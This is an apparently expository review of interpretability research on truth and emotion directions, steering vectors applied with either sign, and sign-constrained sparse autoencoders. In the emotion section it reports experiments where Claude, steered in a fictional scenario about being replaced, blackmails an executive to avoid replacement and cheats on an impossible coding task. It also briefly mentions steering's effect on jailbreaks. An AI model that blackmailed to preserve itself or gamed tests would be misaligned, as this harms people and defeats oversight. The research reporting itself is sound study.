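Truth directions also shift a model's verdicts both ways, from false to true and from true to false. Marks and Tegmark asked models to label statements about the meaning of Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the direction to the activations on false statements and subtracted it on true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong verdict as it normally was in the right one. With a difference-in-means direction learned from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for false to true and 0.97 for true to false. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 and 0.95.

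A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, without any true or false statements, also scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, even though it classified truth poorly. A direction that moves the verdict both ways therefore isn't necessarily a truth axis. The prompt also allowed only two answers, so the model couldn't label a statement's truth value as unknown.

Models plausibly learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because doing so helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Distinguishing the two kinds of text improved the network's predictions of what came next, and it developed a linear separation between them.

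### True, false and neither

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) supplements true and false statements with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned whether these are true. Across 16 open models, probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with high confidence, rather than placing them near the boundary.

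The researchers then trained separate probes to distinguish true statements from all others and false statements from all others. If truth had a single axis, the two probes' directions should have a cosine near −1, but they were less opposed than that. The effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the two vectors span, would be near 1 for a single axis. It was 1.73 for a probe on the last token and 1.93 for the researchers' own method, which uses every token.

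This variant of the neutral control counts false statements among the "others" for the truth probe and true statements among the "others" for the falsehood probe. If the probes were differences in means and the three groups were equal in size, the right-hand column of the first table would give the vectors (3, −1.5) and (−1.5, 3), with a cosine of −0.8 instead of 0. The design therefore biases the two directions toward opposition, which makes the lack of opposition more convincing.

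The method with the higher value has the opposite bias, however. Both of its probes also had to distinguish the word that completes a statement from the words before it, which makes their directions more alike. The last-token probe avoids that problem and still gave 1.73. The invented names remain a weakness because they may activate a feature for unfamiliar words. The steering experiment didn't test whether the falsehood direction works on its own, because it used only the truth probe's direction and combined the effects of adding and subtracting it into a single score.

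*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar split without using invented names. The task was to decide whether one sentence makes another true, false or unknown when either may contain a negation. One subspace represented whether the two sentences describe the same event, which separates "unknown" from the other two answers, and another represented whether their polarity agrees, which separates true from false. Changing both subspaces together turned "unknown" into the correct verdict more reliably than changing either alone. In the notation above, x represents whether there is a verdict and y represents which verdict it is. True and false can therefore be opposites on y even though "unknown" is not simply halfway between them.

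### Emotion

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found that the main axis among emotions was valence, the scale from unpleasant to pleasant. It averaged a model's activations for each of nine emotions and took the first principal component of the averages. Because there are more than two emotions, researchers can find the main axis this way without choosing its poles in advance. The paper recommends this over contrasting positive and negative text, which "forces a sign" and mixes pleasantness with intensity. The same procedure on an image model produced scores that correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of 11,811 pictures.

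In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found the same main axis in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second explained 15% and roughly matched intensity. The vectors for joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity.

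We can't use that cosine to answer our question, because the baseline was the average emotion instead of neutral text. Suppose every emotional story has 2 units of a general "emotional" feature, while joy adds +2 of valence and sadness adds −2. If we write these as (emotional, valence) and measure from neutral text at (0, 0), joy is (2, 2) and sadness is (2, −2), so their cosine is 0. The average emotion is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which have a cosine of −1. The researchers used neutral transcripts only to find and remove directions unrelated to emotion. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* also used neutral passages this way in its 2026 experiments, which built a steering vector from four pleasant and four unpleasant states.

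The zero point of such an axis also depends on the list of emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the analysis on a Gemma model without chat training and found 93 of the 171 emotions on the negative side. Human ratings of the words predicted an even larger negative majority, so the imbalance came from the word list, not the model.

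*Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to a neutral control, because it measured seven emotional framings of a prompt against a calm baseline in small models. Calm is itself a tone, though, so it is an imperfect neutral point. The first principal component had a cosine of 0.95 with a hand-made positive-to-negative axis, but the most opposed pair, curiosity and urgency, had a cosine of only −0.25, an angle of about 105 degrees. These two directions are much closer to perpendicular than to opposite, although the study calls them "geometrically opposite". Approval and urgency were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.96, which suggests that the vectors share a large component for pressure or intensity. The result shows that a clear valence axis can exist among vectors that are not opposites.

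Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied Claude's emotion vectors by the matrix that turns activations into word scores, and listed the words that each vector promotes and suppresses. The suppressed words indicate what lies at the vector's negative end. The sad vector suppresses "excited", and the calm vector suppresses "desperate". The happy vector suppresses "anger" and "angry" more than any word for sadness. The loving vector's most suppressed words include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which suggest detachment rather than hatred. When a user wrote that they were *not* feeling an emotion, the projection onto that emotion's vector fell to near zero in the later layers, without becoming strongly negative. This fits the absence of the emotion better than its opposite. In GPT-2, by contrast, negation moved words to the other side of the sentiment direction.

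For some emotions, steering had effects in both directions. The researchers tested Claude in a fictional scenario where it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. The multipliers below are fractions of the average length of an activation.

| Vector | Multiplier −0.05 | Multiplier +0.05 |
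|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

On a programming task with an impossible speed requirement, adding the desperate vector and subtracting the calm vector each made the model cheat every time, but the text it produced differed. Its reasoning showed no visible emotion when the desperate vector was added, whereas it wrote outbursts in capital letters when the calm vector was subtracted. The negative end of calm therefore has a consistent meaning, something like agitation, but it isn't the same as desperation.

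Steering toward opposite emotions can also affect coherence differently. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters scored text on a ten-point scale after steering toward joy or anger. Average valence was 7.3 for joy and 1.1 for anger. Coherence was 8.5 for joy but only 2.4 for anger, which produced garbled and extremely profane text.

In Claude, positive and negative emotions usually had opposite effects on preferences. Adding the blissful vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding the hostile vector made it less likely. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's projection predicted the model's choices without steering. In the blackmail scenario, however, adding either the happy or the sad vector reduced the rate of blackmail, so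 valence alone could not predict the model's behavior.

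## Does subtracting a steering vector do the opposite of adding it?

Claude's "desperate" and "calm" vectors changed its behaviour in both directions. In a much smaller network that solves mazes, one steering vector worked only when researchers subtracted it, and another worked only when they added it.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

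To compute the cheese vector, the researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse on its starting square both times. In each run they recorded 32,768 activations about halfway through the network, then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of the mouse's route, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. Adding the vector changed very little. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the effect of subtracting the vector didn't come only from disturbing the network.

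In a follow-up post, Turner computed a top-right vector from two versions of another maze. In one version the mouse could reach the top-right corner, while in the other the open squares stopped short of it. The vector was the activations for the first version minus those for the second. Adding it drew the mouse toward the top right, even in mazes that weren't used to compute it, but subtracting it had little effect.

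Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector changes whether the network detects cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting the vector hides the cheese, but adding it can't make visible cheese more visible. A commenter on Turner's post similarly proposed that the top-right vector changes the mouse's perception of the maze and not its values. With the vector added, the mouse behaves as if a path led all the way to the corner. If so, subtracting the vector in a maze without such a path would have nothing to remove.

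Other results support this reading for the cheese vector. A cheese vector from one maze usually failed in another, but it worked if the cheese was in the same place. The researchers also found a grid of activations that were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting one of these activations to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the matching square, even though there was no cheese there. Adding a cheese signal can therefore work where none exists. The researchers suspected that the negative values in this grid meant nothing.

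However, the mouse still had room to seek cheese more often, because in mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner, the unmodified mouse reached the cheese only 69.1% of the time. If there is a ceiling, it must be in an earlier step, such as detecting the cheese. The idea that the subtraction hides the cheese isn't a complete explanation either, because the mouse sometimes behaved differently after the subtraction than it did in the same maze without the cheese.

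Turner also tried the method on networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller regions, and subtraction worked in nearly all of them. In the network trained on a 6×6 region, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze where this had failed in the 5×5 network. The perception reading fits this result only if the cheese signal in the 6×6 network could still get stronger.

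### The odd and even parts of a response

We can describe such cases by splitting the effect of a push into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that doesn't. Let r(a) be the score we care about, such as the probability of going to the cheese, after we add a times the direction d. A negative a means subtraction. Then

odd part = [r(a) − r(−a)] / 2

even part = [r(a) + r(−a)] / 2 − r(0).

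Adding the vector changes the score by the even part plus the odd part, and subtracting it changes the score by the even part minus the odd part, so the two effects are exact opposites only if the even part is zero.

In Claude's blackmail test, adding the desperate vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. The odd part is therefore (72 − 0)/2 = 36 points, and the even part is (72 + 0)/2 − 22 = 14 points. The even part doesn't indicate damage here, because the rate could not fall by more than 22 points. If one sign has no effect, as was nearly true of adding the cheese vector, the odd and even parts are equal in size.

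For small pushes, the odd part usually dominates. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the model's output after a small push as a linear change plus a remainder that grows with a². For a single score this gives

r(a) ≈ r(0) + ba + ca²,

where ba is the odd part and ca² the even part. Suppose b = 10 and c = −2, so that any push does some harm. At a = 0.5, the odd part is 5 and the even part −0.5, so addition raises the score by 4.5 and subtraction lowers it by 5.5. At a = 5, the odd part is 50 and the even part −50. Addition now does nothing, and subtraction lowers the score by 100. A researcher who tested only the larger strength would conclude that the vector works in one direction, even though both signs worked almost equally well at the smaller one.

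The rule fails if b is zero. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) cites a theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues about cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Under its assumptions, a small push has no first-order effect on the training set's cross-entropy, and the leading term is quadratic. Adding and subtracting a small multiple of the vector may therefore move a concept score in opposite directions but change prediction quality in the same way.

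### A threshold and a ceiling

The approximation also fails where the response has a sharp corner. Suppose a unit in a later layer receives an input s that rises with the concept. Its output is zero until s reaches 1, then rises one for one, and stops rising when s reaches 5:

u(s) = min(max(s − 1, 0), 4).

The table shows its output before and after a push of 2 in each direction.

| Starting input | Output before | After subtracting 2 | After adding 2 |
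|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The same unit and vector produce every pattern, depending on the starting input. From 0, only addition works, as with the top-right vector. From 6, only subtraction works, as with the cheese vector. From −2 or 8, neither addition nor subtraction works, although a push of more than 3 would work in one direction. From exactly 1, even a tiny push works in only one direction.

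Averaging over prompts can hide this asymmetry. If half of the prompts start at 0 and half at 6, the average output is 2. Adding the vector raises that average to 2.5 and subtracting it lowers the average to 1.5, so the average response is symmetrical even though no prompt responds to both addition and subtraction.

Real responses are likely to be smoother. Pinto reports that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived an S-shaped curve in a simplified model that shifts along the strength axis with the context. To measure this shift in practice, Pinto steered six models at many strengths, both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, steering reached half its maximum effect at a strength of 33.0 in chat but 20.6 in the agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order was reversed, with 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score, the vector had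 more effect in the agent at some strengths and more in chat at others.

Comparing addition with subtraction at a single strength has the same problem, because one may have reached the steep part of its curve while the other is still on a flat part.

### Two opposite answers to choose from

The format of a test can also make steering look symmetrical. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour. One set asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Each steering vector was the mean activation on answers that matched the behaviour minus the mean activation on answers that didn't.

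The score was the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other, where a logit is a token's raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Because there are only two answers, less preference for one (such as quick money) is automatically more preference for the other (waiting). The test therefore treats every behaviour as bipolar, much like the theory of ordered word pairs.

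Braun averaged this score over the questions at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and used its slope as the measure of steerability. Since the multipliers are symmetrical around zero, the slope is

Σλm(λ) / Σλ²,

where m(λ) is the average score at multiplier λ. Any even part of m cancels out of this sum. Suppose a vector raises the score by 1 per unit when added and does nothing when subtracted. Its slope is 0.5, the same as for a vector that changes the score by 0.5 per unit in both directions. The slope is a reasonable summary of how strongly a vector steers, but it can't tell us whether both signs work.

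Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours Braun could steer reliably. Each pair of examples has a difference vector, and the first property was how closely these vectors agreed in direction. The steering vector is their average, and when they agreed more, it had a larger effect and backfired on fewer questions. When they disagree, some examples may need the steering vector subtracted instead of added. For example, if three quarters of the differences are (1, 0) and one quarter are (−1, 0), the average is (0.5, 0), and adding it pushes the second group the wrong way.

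The second predictor was how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector, measured as the gap between their averages divided by their spread. The spread matters because a gap of 4 separates two groups clearly if each has a standard deviation of 1, but hardly at all if each has a standard deviation of 8. *What Can We Actually Steer?*, a 2025 study of 50 behaviours, found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering, but it didn't divide the gap by the spread, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one.

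### Suppressing a concept

Free-form answers let us examine what remains in a model's response after we subtract a steering vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced a training method called RePS in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* and tested it on AxBench, a benchmark of hundreds of concepts such as "terms related to apple trees". Each training pair consists of a response with the concept and an ordinary response to the same instruction.

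RePS doesn't train the two directions as mirror images. In the positive direction, it adds the vector and makes the response with the concept more likely than the ordinary one. In the negative direction, it makes the ordinary response more likely after the edit

x − max(0, d·x)d,

where d is the vector scaled to length 1. This edit removes a positive projection but leaves a negative one alone, so it treats the concept as one-sided. An earlier method, BiPO, used a symmetrical objective and simply swapped the preferred and rejected responses when the sign changed. BiPO was much worse at adding concepts, with a score of 0.199 compared with 0.756 for RePS at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. This isn't good evidence against symmetry, though, because BiPO also keeps the steered model close to the original one, and Wu and colleagues think that this is what limited it.

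To test suppression, they subtracted multiples of the trained vector, using test prompts rewritten so that the model would normally mention the concept. Otherwise the concept would usually be missing anyway, and a vector that did nothing would get full marks for suppression. The final score, from 0 to 2, combined absence of the concept with fluency and relevance to the prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, subtracting the RePS vector scored 1.035, while a written instruction to avoid the concept scored 1.297. Subtraction scored higher when users tried to override the instruction. In a test with 20 rules about the form of an answer, it scored 0.870 on the same model, compared with 0.427 for an instruction placed before the user's message.

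Subtraction worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language. It worked less well against the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first group differs more from the model's usual output and so provides a stronger training signal. Another possible reason is that a model can simply omit an emoji but has to replace the past tense with another tense, and a vector that represents only the presence of the past tense doesn't specify which one.

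These results show that subtraction can remove a concept that is present, but not that it produces an opposite, which would be hard to identify for most AxBench concepts.

### Side effects and sycophancy

Side effects sometimes reverse with the sign too. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noticed that weak steering toward an unrelated concept sometimes improved a model's performance on other tasks. To find out why, they steered Gemma-2-2B-it in both directions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For some methods, reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the direction and could not be explained as the effect of any small disturbance.

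In the terms used above, the effect's odd part is larger than its even part if subtracting the vector turns the gain into a loss, and the two parts are equal if the gain disappears. But MMLU accuracy measures a side effect of steering, so it can't show whether subtraction suppressed the concept itself.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a more regular pattern for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When adding a vector made jailbreaks more successful, subtracting it made them less successful by roughly the same amount.

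*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested steering on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It compared a difference-in-means vector for sycophancy with persona vectors, which represent characters or roles. Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy, and so did adding vectors for critical roles. In a Qwen model, the two curves converged at strengths of about ±200.

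We would expect this if an axis ran from agreement to criticism. But the score measures only sycophancy, so a model that became indifferent to the user's opinion could get the same score as one that became critical. The study's ten random vectors also changed the score by amounts that varied with steering strength, and the model's output degraded in some conditions at ±500.

### Vectors that work backwards

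Adding some vectors weakens the concept and subtracting them strengthens it, the reverse of what we would expect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such vectors in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They computed a difference in means for each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention block. They tested five concepts, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. They kept the heads that separated the examples well and steered them one at a time with more than 40 strengths, leaving out strengths that spoiled the answers.

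In Qwen 2.5 14B, a random wealth-seeking example had a higher projection on one head's vector than a random contrasting example 97% of the time. But adding that vector made the model choose fewer wealth-seeking answers, and subtracting it made the model choose more. The wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the strength went from negative to positive, so both signs had an effect. Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors like this one for all 15 combinations of model and concept. They picked out the three strongest in each, so we can't infer how common such vectors are.

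Adding an inverted vector moved the projections in later heads, on average, toward the absence of the concept, even before the model had begun its answer. Using the direction of this change, the researchers correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors, half inverted and half regular. They then used it to decide which vectors to reverse in a standard method that steers many heads at once, which improved the results in 27 of 30 tests.

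The correct sign therefore depends on what later layers do with the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. In its model of how concepts combine, the sign of the steering effect cannot be predicted from the steering vector and the difference vector alone.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two steering vectors, the difference in means and the first principal component, for five traits in two models. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet steering with either gave similar sentiment scores. They conclude that very different vectors can be equivalent in practice, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much at the strength they used. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same method could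 have returned the reversed vector. If the component had a substantial effect, the reversed vector should have had the opposite effect.

### Four explanations

When a steering vector works in only one direction, there are at least four possible reasons. The concept may already be absent or at its maximum, the steering may be too weak to cross a threshold in a later layer, the contrast examples may have lacked the concept instead of showing its opposite, or the steering may have damaged the model.

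The first explanation fits the maze results best. The third can explain why subtracting the top-right vector failed in a maze with no path to the corner, since this pushes the activations past the point that represents no path, into a region that no example covers. It doesn't explain why adding the cheese vector also failed, since that pushes toward the presence of cheese, which the examples included. Damage explains neither failure, because both pushes left the mouse's behaviour almost unchanged.

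In language models, whether there is anything for subtraction to suppress depends partly on which prompts the researchers choose. Wu and colleagues made sure that there was. Pinto points out that when steering drives refusal down to its floor, the final level doesn't show how much refusal there was to remove. If prompts rarely trigger the concept, subtraction will look ineffective on a test that measures the drop and completely effective on a test that measures only the final level.

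A threshold is harder to rule out, since it also produces a flat stretch in the curve. If the concept is absent and has no opposite, no amount of subtraction will produce one, but if there is a threshold, subtraction should start to have an effect at a high enough strength. None of the results above clearly shows an effect that is delayed for only one sign. Pinto's curves do show that the useful range of strengths changes with the context, so a null result at one strength is weak evidence.

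The third explanation is that the choice of pairs limited what subtraction could achieve. Braun's pairs contained two opposed answers, while the AxBench pairs contained a concept and its absence. We can't compare the two sets of results directly because the models, training methods and scores all differ. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did compare both kinds of vector and found the two-pole kind much stronger, but they scored the edited activations, not the text a model then wrote.

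Steering damages outputs at high strengths. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to −0.005 at 43, after the outputs had become incoherent. Steering can also damage outputs at strengths chosen to work well. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B-it with the difference in means, using the strength that worked best overall. Averaged over 50 concepts, this raised concept expression by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered fluency by 0.26 and relevance to the instruction by 0.27.

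When the aim is to suppress a concept, damage can look like success, because garbled text doesn't contain the concept either. Torop and colleagues therefore gave garbled answers the worst possible score, whether they were trying to promote or suppress the concept. But damage alone can't explain Yang and colleagues' MMLU gains, or why some of those gains turned into losses when the sign changed.

None of the four explains the inverted vectors. A threshold or a ceiling can block a vector's effect but can't reverse it, and the inverted vectors worked at strengths that left the answers intact. Some heads may detect a concept and then dampen it, so strengthening their signal would reduce the concept. Torop and colleagues treat the change in later heads as a symptom of the inversion and don't claim to have found its cause.

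### An experiment to tell them apart

A single experiment could distinguish between the four explanations for a concept that has an opposite, such as sentiment. It would need three groups of prompts, which the model normally answers positively, neutrally and negatively, and two vectors of equal length, one from positive minus negative examples and one from positive minus neutral examples. Researchers would add and subtract each vector at many strengths, starting with very small ones, and do the same with random vectors of the same length. They would score positive sentiment, negative sentiment and coherence separately, and report each group of prompts separately, so that averages couldn't hide effects that appear only when adding or only when subtracting.

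| Reason one sign fails | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| Concept absent or at its ceiling | The sign that fails on one group of prompts works on another |
| Threshold in a later layer | The sign has no effect up to some strength, then works while the text is still coherent |
| Examples showed absence, not an opposite | Subtracting the positive-minus-negative vector makes neutral answers negative, but subtracting the positive-minus-neutral vector doesn't |
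| General damage | Coherence falls with both signs, and random vectors change the scores by similar amounts |

The third row applies only if the network stores positive and negative sentiment at least partly as separate features. If it stores them on a single axis, subtracting either vector should produce negative answers. An inverted vector would produce a response with the wrong sign at small strengths on all three groups of prompts.

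## Why do most sparse autoencoders find only one-sided features?

Standard sparse autoencoders can only return one-sided latents because they set every negative value to zero, regardless of how the network itself uses those values. Researchers don't have to choose any contrast examples to use them, but this restriction makes them poorly suited to finding out whether a network stores positive and negative sentiment on one axis or as two separate features.

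### From activation to code and back

An SAE processes one activation x at a time.

1. The encoder computes one number for each latent, u = Wx + e, where W is a matrix of learned weights and e is a vector of learned constants.
2. An activation function (a different use of the word "activation") sets most of these numbers to zero. The result, z, is the code.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, and b, the bias, is the decoder's output when every latent is off.

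Training adjusts W, e, D and b to minimise a loss, such as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One dictionary for GPT-2 small has 12,288 latents to describe activations of 768 numbers each, and at most 76 latents are active at a time.

Three activation functions are common. ReLU replaces u with max(u, 0). JumpReLU leaves u unchanged if it reaches a positive threshold and otherwise returns zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

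TopK rules out negative values a little less explicitly than the other two. The original version, tested on images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), kept the k highest values, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the same rule. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, applies ReLU first. In practice the ReLU makes little difference, because with thousands of latents and a small k there are nearly always k positive values to keep. A value of −8 ranks below 0.1, so it becomes zero with or without ReLU.

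Classical sparse coding, the older method behind SAEs, allows negative amounts of a direction. It penalises −2 and 2 equally, so one direction can represent both ends of an axis. The ban on negative amounts is characteristic of another family of methods, which includes non-negative matrix factorisation. As Barez and colleagues describe it, neither the directions nor their amounts can contain negative numbers, so each component can only add to the whole. Network activations do contain negative numbers, so researchers mostly use a looser version that allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the amounts. A standard SAE follows the same rule.

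SAE latents are one-sided because of an assumption built into the SAE, so their one-sidedness isn't evidence that the model's own features are one-sided. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls this assumption "a common but non-essential choice".

### Sparsity without the ban on negative values

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, who wrote *AbsTopK*, showed that this choice is separate from sparsity. They started from classical sparse coding, which looks for the code z that minimises

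½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z),

where R is a sparsity penalty. One way to solve this problem is the proximal gradient method, which alternates between two moves. The first changes the code to reduce the reconstruction error. The second corrects the result u to take account of the penalty, by replacing it with

prox(u) = the z that minimises ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z).

This balances staying close to u against keeping the penalty small. If the method starts from z = 0 and uses a step size of 1, the first move gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), the dot product of x − b with each decoder direction. An SAE stops after this one round. It replaces Dᵀ and the constant −Dᵀb with learned values W and e, which gives the encoder Wx + e, and it uses its activation function as the correction.

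Different penalties produce the familiar activation functions. If the penalty on a latent is proportional to its value z, and z can't be negative, minimising ½(z − u)² + λz gives z = u − λ, or zero if that is negative. This is ReLU with a shift of λ. If the penalty is instead a fixed λ for any nonzero value, keeping z = u adds λ to the objective, while setting z to zero adds ½u². The latent therefore keeps the value u once u reaches √(2λ) and is zero below that, which is JumpReLU. Limiting the number of active latents to k gives TopK.

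In all three cases the penalty removes small values, and a separate constraint removes negative ones. With λ = 0.5, a value of 1.5 or −1.5 becomes:

| Penalty | 1.5 | −1.5 with the constraint | −1.5 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Fixed charge | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The first row also shows a known defect of the proportional penalty, which shrinks every active value toward zero.

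If we drop the non-negativity constraint from TopK, we get AbsTopK, which keeps the k values largest in magnitude, with their signs. Here are five invented encoder outputs with k = 2.

| Latent | Encoder output | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | −3.4 | 0 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the five decoder directions are perpendicular and keeping all five values would rebuild the activation perfectly, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. This is 12.73 for TopK and 3.42 for AbsTopK.

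But TopK can reach the same error with a sixth latent that points the opposite way to latent 2, so forbidding negative values requires an extra latent but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The derivation shows that a code can be sparse without this constraint, but not whether networks have many axes for which dropping it would help.

### When one axis becomes two latents

Some standard SAEs do contain such opposite pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They scored each latent by how closely another latent reversed both its encoder and decoder directions, with 1 for an exact reversal. Most of these latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, in GPT-2 and Gemma models.

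They then removed the space spanned by the frequent latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned very few frequent latents, whereas removing the space spanned by an equal number of rarer latents had no such effect. The lines are therefore in the model, even if the SAE splits each one into two halves. Some track a token's distance from the start of its sentence or paragraph, a quantity that a model needs almost all the time. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear when the activation function permits both signs, as we would expect if the constraint had created them.

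Latents that are active less often scored lower, so most of them don't seem to have an exact opposite. This fits the idea that many concepts are one-sided. But an SAE might also miss an axis whose two ends don't point in exactly opposite directions, as is the case for many emotion vectors.

A latent without a partner doesn't prove that a concept is one-sided either. Dorrell solved the case where the data vary along a single line and the code can't be negative. The best SAE needs only one latent if more than half of the data are exactly at one end, and two opposite latents otherwise. This is because training also chooses the bias b. With a small sparsity penalty, the best bias is the median of the data, and the SAE then needs a latent for each side of the median that has data.

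Suppose that 60% of tokens are formal, at +1 on a formality axis, and 40% are informal, at −1. If the bias is 0, the SAE needs two latents, and their average total activity is 1. If the bias is +1, it needs only one latent, which is 2 on informal tokens and 0 on formal ones, for an average of 0.8. A sparsity penalty on total activity therefore favors the second solution. Both ends of the axis are meaningful, but a researcher who inspects this solution will find a latent only for informality, because the bias already represents formality, the more common end.

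### How well AbsTopK worked

The AbsTopK paper compares JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than the other two at most of the sparsity levels tested. It also preserved more of the model's ability to predict text when the reconstructions replaced the model's own activations.

They report seven probing and steering tasks and give full scores for six, which come from SAEBench, a public benchmark. Some of the six test whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, or whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language. Running the six tasks at two layers in each of the four models gives 48 comparisons. AbsTopK had the best score in 40, tied in one and lost seven. One loss was on Gemma2-2B, where it came last of the three at one layer in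 a test of whether a general latent stays active when a more specific one applies.

AbsTopK scored highest in every comparison on two tasks. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so that it confuses profession with gender. The researchers switch off the latents that seem to carry gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. A score of 1 would match a classifier trained directly on profession. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK scored 0.35, JumpReLU 0.28 and TopK 0.26.

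Part of that lead may come from the task itself, which switches off a set number of latents. A single signed latent can cover both "man" and "woman", while a standard SAE needs two. The other task, targeted probe perturbation, doesn't have this problem. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains, it sets the latents most important for one class to zero and compares the damage to that class with the damage to the others. It would therefore penalise a latent that had a second class at its negative end. AbsTopK still led on this task by 0.01 to 0.06. However, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* leaves out both tasks because a 2026 audit questioned their reliability.

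The AbsTopK paper also compares steering with latents to steering with the difference in means. In each pair of numbers below, the first is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the second is the score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
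| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
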